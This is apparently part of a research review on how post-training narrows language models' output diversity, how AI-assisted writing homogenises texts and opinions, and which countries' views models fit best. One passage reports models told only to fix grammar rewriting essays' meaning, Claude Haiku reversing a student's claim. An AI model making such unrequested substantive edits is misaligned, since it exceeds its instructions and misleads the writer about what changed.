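The theory so far concerns preference training, but much of the narrowing can happen earlier. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this narrowing stage by stage in Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developer released the intermediate versions. They tested 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested topics.

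Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and calculated the average distance between them. The versions belong to three lines that start from the same base model. *Think* models write out their reasoning before they answer, *Instruct* models answer directly, and *RL-Zero* models are trained with reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO first. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged across tasks.

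| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

DPO, the preference training used here, removed a lot of variety from the Instruct models' answers but little from the Think models', probably because those had little variety left after SFT. The reinforcement learning stage rewarded answers that a program could check and had no KL penalty, so the derivation above does not apply to it directly.

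Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep loss of variety to its SFT data. All of its example answers came from two other AI models, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources. Instruct training started from the Think model after SFT, and the broader data restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. This fits their explanation, but it isn't a controlled test, since the two datasets also differed in other ways. The final models were about equally narrow, so broader data seems to have delayed the loss more than it prevented it.

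The answers narrowed more in content than in wording. On average, a set of 16 answers from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, compared with about 1.8 for the finished models. In stories, the Think models' vocabulary became more varied while their plots and themes became more alike. A user who asks again for a second opinion may well get the same opinion in different words.

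When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning first, the answers remained about as similar to one another as before, though accuracy fell by 8 to 32 percentage points on tasks with checkable answers. The training itself had evidently changed which answers the models tend to give.

One of the largest drops, 78%, came in the Think models' answers to PRISM, a dataset that Karouzos and colleagues included to test whether training imposes a single perspective on contested topics. A second measure found that these answers still often contradicted each other, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the models lost most of their viewpoints. They may have kept several positions and expressed them in similar terms, or they may have been inconsistent. The Instruct models' answers contradicted each other less, so a real narrowing of positions is more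 likely for them, though neither measure can show which views disappeared.

A base model gives many different answers to a maths problem partly because many of them are wrong, so some of the lost variety was worth losing. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. Removing wrong answers explained more than 90% of the loss on one set of programming problems and 62% on another. It explained between 36% and 43% on mathematics, and only about 17% on a test of following formatting instructions.

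Nobody can make the same calculation for PRISM or for stories, because those tasks have no answer key. An AI judge did prefer the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the number of distinct stories in a set of 16 fell from the equivalent of 6.9 to about 2.6. Each reader gets a better story, and the loss of variety shows only when many readers compare theirs. Whether people's own writing becomes more alike when they use such models is a separate question.

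### When fine-tuning widens the range

SFT caused most of the narrowing in the Think models, but it does not have to narrow a model. SFT trains a model to reproduce its examples in the proportions in which they occur. Training on enough examples that vary more than the model's current answers should therefore make its answers more varied.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this on four small post-trained models, using answers from three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. For each question, they gave the model a demographic group to represent and calculated how likely two of its answers were to match. They divided this by the chance that two real members of the group gave the same answer. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half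 as many effective choices.

Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they were clearly too uniform. After training on more than roughly 3,000 human answers, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer answers could make a model much more uniform. The one model that had started close to the human level reached a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

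The results for programming were more mixed. Before training, two of the models wrote programs that were more alike than human programmers' were, and the other two wrote programs that were less alike. Training on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level, making the first two models' programs more varied and the other two's less varied.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the chance of two answers matching cannot differ between a model and a population by more than the square root of the KL divergence between their answer distributions. A model that imitates a population well enough must therefore give answers that vary about as much as the population's. Preference training does not guarantee this, because its target is more extreme than the ratings, and collecting more ratings only helps the model reach that target.

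A model's answers can be as varied as a group's and still misrepresent the group's views. For example, if 70% of the public supports a policy and 30% opposes it, a model that supports it in 30% of its answers and opposes it in 70% is just as divided as the public but reverses the majority and minority views.

### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default need not be a problem if users can change it. For example, an assistant might give an even-handed answer on assisted dying by default, but argue the case against it well when asked. Steerability is how faithfully a model adopts a perspective on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training a model towards one side can damage its steerability as well as shift its default.

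They used questions about everyday decisions on which cultures tend to differ. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a scale such as individualism to collectivism. For each of six scales, they trained one copy of a model towards one end and another copy towards the other. They did this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also used DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1.

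Under SFT, the models' default shifted within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, and they chose the favoured side on nearly all test questions. The shift extended to work and family, which the researchers had left out of training, so the models had learned a general leaning. It also appeared when the models answered in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

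Steerability fell more gradually. The researchers described one side as a principle and told the models to answer according to it, even if the models would otherwise recommend something else. At first the models could follow either side. As training went on, they increasingly chose the favoured answer whichever side the prompt asked for, and by the end the Llama models' steerability was near zero.

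Stronger optimisation made the loss worse in both RLHF and DPO. Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the β used here, so their 10 corresponds to 0.1. They report that steerability falls as their β rises, which means it falls as the β used here gets smaller and the KL penalty weakens.

To test whether models failed to take the other side because they could not recognize it, the researchers showed them the same questions and descriptions but asked only which answer expressed the principle. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model could no longer identify the matching answer. In a smaller number of cases, it identified the answer correctly but still did not give it.

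They then trained the final Llama models on these identification questions alone. After a few updates, both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their default. In principle, then, a developer could keep a chosen default and still let users override it.

However, it may be too strong to say that the model no longer recognises the other view. A model that had learned to pick one kind of option whatever the question would fail both tests, even if it still understood the opposing view. Some models that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for it in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training. The quick recovery also suggests the knowledge was still there. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts for the two tasks were similarly worded, so practice on one may have carried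 over to the other.

The training was also deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial post-training mixes many aims and probably has few examples that promote a single value this strongly. The experiment shows that a developer can unintentionally lose steerability and that testing only the model's default behavior would not reveal the loss, but it does not show how much steerability current products have lost.

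### Whether different models give the same answers

If raters at different companies share the same majority views or the same preference for familiar text, the companies' models should also become more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for this similarity. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, collected 50 answers to each from 25 models, and compared the embeddings of the answers on a scale where 1 means identical.

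Individual models often gave similar answers to the same request, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

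The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the models' answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They did not establish why the models agree. Shared pretraining text, post-training and training on other models' output are all possible causes, so we can't conclude from the study that preference training is responsible.

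Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the comparison weak. The original study's reference point was the similarity between answers to *different* requests, which is only about 0.1. For example, a blurb for an invented religion has little in common with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same request would look very similar by that standard, whoever wrote them. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts that this figure only gives a sense of the scale and is not a matched baseline.

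Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a harder test that compares answers expressing different ideas in response to the same request. One answer might compare time to a river and another to a thief. These pairs have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8, depending on how the researchers decided which ideas counted as different. Much of the similarity in the original study therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

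After this correction, the models still seem to repeat ideas, though less than the first comparison suggested. In the original data, about 61% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is roughly two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found a different pattern in the metaphors for time. They collected 750 new answers from 15 more recent models and had an AI model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A sculptor was the next most common, at 18.4%, and a weaver appeared in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors. In a set of answers that the original researchers shared, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving.

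This contradicts the description of two clusters, but it hardly makes the models look more original, since the answers have one dominant idea and a long tail of rare ones. The tail matters for what developers can do because the models can already produce other metaphors, and a different prompt might draw them out. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so they make the problem look worse than answers on a typical topic would.

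Neither study measured how often people repeat one another's ideas. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and a group of people might choose that comparison as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people recruited online, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

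## What assisted writing does to the variety of texts and ideas

An assistant that gives different users similar text does not necessarily make their writing more alike, because people choose what to ask for, ignore some suggestions and rewrite others. To find out how much of the similarity remains in what people write, researchers have run experiments with writers and tracked changes in published text. Most of these studies compare writing with AI to writing without it, but one early experiment also isolates the effect of alignment.

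### Writing with and without a feedback-trained model

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 experienced writers through Upwork. In each session, a writer produced three short essays on questions such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" They wrote one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press tab to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them. The experiment produced 100 essays of each kind.

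The writers used the two models about equally and accepted a suggestion roughly 70% of the times they asked for one. To compare content, Padmakumar and He had GPT-3.5 list each essay's key points and measured how much these overlapped with the key points of other essays on the same topic.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
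| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Share of the text that came from the model | none | 36% | 32% |

Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, with a modest increase in similarity of about 8%. The increase came mainly from the text InstructGPT supplied. The writers' own text was about as varied as before.

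Every writer worked in all three settings, with the order and topics randomized, so the experiment is good evidence that InstructGPT caused the difference. It is slightly weaker evidence that human feedback caused it, because two commercial models can differ in other ways. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, and SFT can account for much of the narrowing inside models.

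Both models are now obsolete, and many people ask an assistant for a whole draft instead of the next few words. The main later trials used newer models but gave every assisted writer a post-trained one, so it remains unclear whether a current base model would preserve the variety of what people write.

### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly chose who worked alone, who could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and who could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

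Writers who could ask for five ideas scored 8% higher than unaided writers on novelty and 9% higher on usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story was). The gains went mostly to people who had done poorly on an earlier creativity test. With five ideas available, their stories were about as good as those of the most creative writers, who gained little.

The assisted stories were also more similar to one another, by 0.9 points on a 100-point scale when writers could request one AI idea and by 0.7 points when they could request up to five. These differences are larger than they seem because the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI while readers as a whole get a narrower range of stories. Because writers were randomly assigned access to AI ideas, the experiment supports a causal claim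 about offering AI help, at least for very short stories by people who were not selected for their creativity.

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models* (2024), 36 people used ChatGPT for some tasks and a creativity tool without AI for others. Their ideas were more alike with ChatGPT, which suggests that sharing a tool doesn't fully explain the similarity.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of this kind. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at d = 0.334. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, so work made with AI scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on similarity.

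A d of 0.334 is a small effect by convention. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen assisted text would have a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen unaided text about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), estimated a much larger loss of diversity. Its estimate of 0.86, on nearly the same scale, would raise the 59% to about 73%. The review covered 28 studies, but probably only some of them measured diversity, because it also examined how creative the work was. Both reviews found a loss of diversity, but its size remains uncertain.

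The loss of variety also depends on the task. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest effect when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and a weaker effect in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may rely more on the model's obvious suggestions.

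De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that a subtle effect can have large consequences when so many people use similar systems. More users would increase the share of all writing that the effect reaches, but they would not increase the effect size, d, because it already describes similarity across a group.

### Texts published since ChatGPT

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. Their research, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers more than 880,000 texts. Most are stories from Reddit, local news articles from the site Patch, or abstracts of computer science preprints. For each month since January 2018, they scored the complexity of the writing and calculated the variance of the scores to measure how much the texts differed.

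After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variance fell over time in all three collections. The timing is consistent with AI causing the decline, but other things could also have changed, such as who posts on Reddit. The preprints were already becoming more uniform before ChatGPT, but did so faster afterwards.

Sourati and colleagues therefore tested whether the share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance. It did for Reddit and the preprints, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data. Even a reliable prediction would not prove that AI caused the changes in variance.

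In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of each sentence, and compared the word choices in its endings with those in the originals. In the English sample, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings, while journalists used it in 16. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

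Juzek then counted each language's 20 most overused words in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with an average increase of 15.1%. Words that the model and journalists had used equally often became 4.5% less common. The results ranged from an 89% increase in Romanian to a 33% decrease in Persian.

The comparison words make it less likely that a general change in news writing explains the increase. However, the mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for that. He calls the findings correlational. They also don't show whether journalists are using AI or have picked up its vocabulary by reading AI-generated text.

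A rise in the use of some words does not show that writing as a whole has become less varied. Juzek says the results do not imply that languages are growing more similar. Gemini's preferred words also matched GPT's only loosely, so people who use different assistants may pick up different habits.

### What a model changes when it edits

Sourati and colleagues also tested directly how models change a text by having GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Their headline figure, a 21% to 50% reduction in the variance of writing complexity, comes from this experiment rather than from the texts people published after ChatGPT.

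The results varied more than that range suggests. One of the significant reductions was about 18%, and when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose by about 23%. Because the experiment compared each text with its own rewrite, the model almost certainly caused the changes. But in practice authors can reject some of a model's changes, so the experiment probably overstates the effect on finished writing.

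Rewriting also made it harder to infer authors' traits from their texts. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess these traits from the original texts, then tested them on the rewrites. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score for political affiliation fell from 0.66 to 0.59, with random guessing at 0.49. For age group it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, close to the 0.24 expected from guessing. After rewriting, the classifiers more often mislabelled authors as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic.

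The traces may not have disappeared entirely. The classifiers had learned only from original texts, and new ones trained on rewrites might find clues that these missed. Losing such traces makes it harder to profile people or discriminate against them based on their writing, but it also hinders researchers and clinicians who look for signs of depression in it.

Two teams seem to disagree about whether rewriting by language models preserves meaning. Sourati and colleagues found that it does, with 87% of similarity scores between originals and rewrites above 0.95 out of 1. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models often changed the meaning. They used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the same drafts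 using the same feedback.

The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, towards support for self-driving cars. The models did this even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku's "grammar" edit reversed the claim to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America was not ready.

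An edit like this barely affects an overall similarity score, because the topic and most of the words stay the same, so both findings can be right. The grammar test was not entirely fair, since the expert's feedback could also ask for better claims or evidence, which gave the models mixed instructions. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models changed the essays' emotional language even more when they made general or minimal edits without the feedback.

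Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, and 27 of those relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among the 45 people who wrote without the model. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without the model took no side, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would.

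Access to the model was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion may have relied on it more, so some of the difference could come from the writers. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem. An assistant trained to be even-handed could well produce more neutral essays, but the experiment did not include a base model to test that explanation.

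The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as the people who wrote alone. Developers may therefore learn little about this kind of loss from users' satisfaction. The 28 people who used the model lightly or not at all wrote essays much like those of the unaided group.

AI writing can also affect decisions. A detector classed 21% of the peer reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues looked at about 9,000 papers that each had one human and one AI review. The AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. Differences between papers cannot explain this, but it might be partly because reviewers who use AI to write their reviews are more lenient anyway.

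### When writers have a reason to differ

Most participants in these experiments had little reason to stand out. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports trials in which some participants did have a reason. In one trial, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 people wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. The researchers randomly assigned whether participants could use GPT-5 mini and whether they could earn a bonus for originality or for technical quality.

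Among people with AI, those who could earn the originality bonus wrote more varied texts, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger trial. They kept using the assistant but copied less of its text. Their work was still less varied than that of people writing alone, and its technical quality was somewhat lower. Only the most original entries earned the originality bonus, while everyone who met the quality standard earned the quality bonus, so competition may explain part of the effect.

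Most participants asked for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, with many stories beginning "I woke up", but participants' edits restored much of the variety. Participants who knew AI tools well relied on them more and produced more similar work. These results suggest that homogenisation depends partly on what schools, employers and publishers reward, which developers do not control.

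How many people use AI matters as well. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average difference between two randomly chosen texts. If a share x of writers use AI, there are three kinds of pair, and

diversity = (1 − x)² × D(unaided) + x² × D(assisted) + 2x(1 − x) × D(mixed)

Here D(unaided) is the average difference between two unaided texts, D(assisted) is the average difference between two assisted texts, and D(mixed) is the average difference between an unaided text and an assisted one. With invented values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 respectively, diversity is 0.80 when nobody uses AI, 0.82 when a fifth of writers do, 0.75 when half do and 0.40 when everyone does. A few assisted texts can make a collection more varied if they differ enough from unaided ones, but their similarity to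 one another matters more as they become common.

In experiments with story writing and scientific hypotheses, Nguyen and colleagues found that diversity generally fell as AI use increased, most steeply when people simply copied the AI's answer. Working through ideas with the AI step by step preserved more variety, as did using a mixture of models and personas instead of one. These results compare different levels of use and do not track a population over time.

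Over time, people might adapt. Researchers in cultural evolution use the term anti-conformity for a tendency to prefer what is rare, which would work against homogenisation once people recognised AI prose as common. There is some evidence of this in vocabulary. Juzek cites research in which the best-known AI words became less frequent after they attracted public attention, while other AI-favoured words continued to rise. Writers may be avoiding only the habits they have heard about.

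### Whether the effect feeds on itself

Assisted writing ends up online, where developers collect text to train new models. If those models learn from a narrower range of writing, their suggestions could become narrower too. Sourati and colleagues expect this but did not test it. Part of this feedback loop already exists, since popular preference datasets contain a lot of synthetic text.

The loop would be stronger if AI also changed what people write without it. Padmakumar and He found no such change, though they looked only at single sessions. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that people's ideas remain more alike on new tasks after they stop using AI. They regard this as preliminary because few studies have tested it.

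In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose a similar loop for beliefs. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them. The users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the next version of the model learns from their increased confidence. The researchers use "lock-in" to mean that a belief becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, even with good evidence.

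Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating the same number. At each step, everyone makes a new measurement with some random error. Each person also hears the AI's estimate and gives it a weight λ₂ relative to their own, while the AI gives each person's estimate a weight λ₁. People do not realise that the AI's estimate already includes theirs, so they mistakenly count their own evidence again.

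Each unit of confidence that the AI expresses reaches N − 1 people, who multiply it by λ₂, and returns to the AI multiplied by λ₁. After one round trip it has become

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is 1 or less, new measurements eventually correct early errors, and everyone arrives at the truth. If it is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent. With 100 people, lock-in occurs if both weights are above 0.1.

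The result is less alarming than it sounds because the model counts any belief that isn't exactly right as "false", so a group could lock in to an answer that is nearly correct. The threshold also seems easy to pass for a product with millions of users only if the weight the AI gives each person stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI averaged its users' opinions instead, λ₁ would shrink as their number grew, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

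Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 nano. Each copy held an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that could see everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of views. The simulated people were language models told to trust the authority, so the result shows that the loop can work under favourable conditions but is weak evidence of how real people would react.

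Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of WildChat conversations between about 167,000 real users and OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages and checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

However, a new version changes many things at once, including what people use it for, and the variety of users' messages is only an indirect sign of what they believe. The evidence was also weaker when Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users. All six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety on these topics fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, perhaps because people were finding new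 uses for the model.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. Chatbot companies could run a stronger test by giving an update to a random half of their users first and comparing what the two groups write.

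## Which countries and cultures the models fit best

A loop between models and their users would be more worrying if the opinions in it came mostly from a few countries. Researchers usually test whose opinions a model comes closest to by asking it survey questions that people in many countries have already answered. The best-known source is the World Values Survey, which has asked about religion, politics and morality since 1981 and whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions. The European Social Survey is narrower, with 50,116 participants from 29 European countries and Israel in its eleventh wave, in 2023 and 2024.

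### How a model's answers become a score

The European Social Survey includes the statement "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn". People respond on a scale from 1 (agree strongly) to 5 (disagree strongly). Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions like this to ten commercial models and measured how close each model came to each respondent:

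fit = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

If the model answers 4 and a respondent answered 2, their fit on this question is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. A respondent who also answered 4 has a fit of 1. Averaging over all the questions gives each person's score, and averaging the scores of people in the same country, religion or income group gives the group's score.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compare whole distributions instead. They have the model state a percentage for each possible answer, then calculate how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move, on average, to match a country's. Statisticians call this the Wasserstein distance. Here are some invented figures for the same statement:

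| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20% | 40% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Model | 5% | 15% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The running totals are 20, 60, 80 and 95 percent for the country and 5, 20, 40 and 80 percent for the model. The gaps between them add up to 110 percentage points, or 1.1 steps. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4 steps, so the fit is 1 − 1.1/4, or 0.725.

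The two methods treat disagreement within a country differently. If half the population chose 1 and half chose 5, any single answer from the model would have an average fit of 0.6 under the first formula. A divided country can therefore score low even if the model isn't biased against it. Under the second formula, a model that reproduced the split would have a fit of 1.

### Which countries come closest

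Liu and colleagues tested eight models on 144 questions from the World Values Survey. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, fitted the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) best, and Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788) worst. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern.

A model can score highly for a country without leaning towards it, because some countries are close to the world average. Liu and colleagues checked this by calculating how well the average of all countries' answers fitted each country. That average fitted Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia better than DeepSeek-R1 did, and fitted the United States about as well. DeepSeek-R1 fitted some developed countries better than the average did, but it fitted most other countries worse, especially developing countries such as Libya, Egypt and Myanmar. This suggests that the model is better described as unusually far from much of the developing world than as closest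 to the United States.

A model does not necessarily fit the people of the country where it was built. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with survey respondents from the three countries, and none fitted its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, fitted China worst of the three, perhaps partly because it was much the smallest. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) used a different questionnaire, based on the psychologist Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, and also found that models favoured the United States, which eight models taken together fitted best of six countries.

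Users can improve the fit by changing the prompt. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the models' average fit with China rose from 0.81 to 0.84 when the prompt was in Chinese, and by about the same amount when an English prompt told the model to answer as a Chinese person. Doing both raised it to 0.86. Neither method is reliable everywhere. GPT-5 fitted Germany no better in German than in English, and in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, asking for a country's perspective made the fit with one of the six countries about 14% worse. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), asking in English for a Chinese perspective improved the fit with China by 30%, about twice as much as switching to Chinese did. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

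### Before and after alignment

These comparisons use finished models, so the poor fit with some countries could come entirely from pretraining text. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) was the first direct test of what alignment changes. It compared two base models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral, with four assistants that other teams had built from them. For three of the assistants, it also tested the version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training.

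The researchers began with dialects of English, using transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The model had to guess the word from the hints, which reflect local life as well as grammar. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024), Nigerian players described chicken as what they eat with jollof rice, while Americans described it as a fast food that comes in strips.

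The base Llama model guessed correctly only about 5% of the time and the base Mistral model about 8%, with little difference between dialects. SFT improved accuracy in all three dialects, but most in American English. The table shows the gain in percentage points for two versions of Mistral.

| Version after SFT | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
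| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

The largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference training then changed little. Similarly, Bhatia and colleagues found that a model's stances on topics such as abortion stay much the same after supervised fine-tuning.

No group of users lost accuracy in absolute terms, and an Indian user would still be better off with the assistant than with the base model. It is also hard to tell whether the base models treated the dialects equally, because they could barely play the game. They may already have contained more information about American life, which couldn't show up in their results until supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained them to do the task. The test measures how well models understand dialects, not whether they are biased against people who write in them.

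Ryan and colleagues found more encouraging results when they tested four assistants on reading comprehension and question answering in nine languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu. Reading comprehension improved significantly in most languages and never got significantly worse, even though the developers had meant to build English assistants. On question answering, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four assistants got worse in Bengali, by between 0.8% and 12.7%.

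The likely reason is the developers' choice of training data. About 13% of Tülu's SFT examples were not in English, mostly because its developers included conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, while Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English. Tülu's data had 71 examples in Bengali out of about 1.3 million, and Zephyr's had none. Ryan and colleagues did not retrain a model with more Bengali to confirm this explanation. If it is right, a developer who filters out other languages to clean an English dataset also makes the model worse for people who speak them.

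To compare opinions, Ryan and colleagues used 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. They scored how closely each model's answers matched each country's, then subtracted each other country's score from the United States' score. A positive difference means the model agreed more with Americans than with people in the other country.

| Compared with | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
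|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The differences are in percentage points. The other assistants showed similar trends, and every model went from agreeing more with Nigeria to agreeing more with the United States. Agreement with Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States.

This is good evidence that post-training shifted the balance towards American opinion, though the shifts are small. They are also relative, so agreement with Jordanians may have fallen, or it may have risen less than agreement with Americans. The researchers used models that others had released, so they could not tell which training choice was responsible. GPT-4 supplied the preference judgements for three of the four assistants, so American raters are not an obvious explanation.

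Ryan and colleagues found that a language model does not always adopt the preferences of the reward model used to train it. The reward model used to train Starling ranked nearly every country below the United States when it scored answers to 554 questions such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' views of foreign countries in Gallup's 2017 polling. Yet Starling did not adopt this ranking, and its preferences remained close to those of other models built on Mistral. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training did not change these preferences because it included no questions about them.

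Later work with a much larger model found another change at the SFT stage. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models short descriptions of real people from 12 countries and asked them to predict each person's answers to World Values Survey questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model's predictions varied 1.22 times as much as people's answers, but 0.59 times as much after SFT. Accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%, which is below the 52.6% from always choosing the most common answer to each question.

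A gap also opened between Western and other countries, and it grew when Ziaei trained the model further on the survey itself. After that training, the model's predictions for Nigerians varied only 11% as much as their real answers, compared with 70% to 87% for Western countries, which makes it look as though nearly all Nigerians agree. A smaller family of models, Qwen 3.5, showed only a small gap at every stage, so a large gap is not inevitable.

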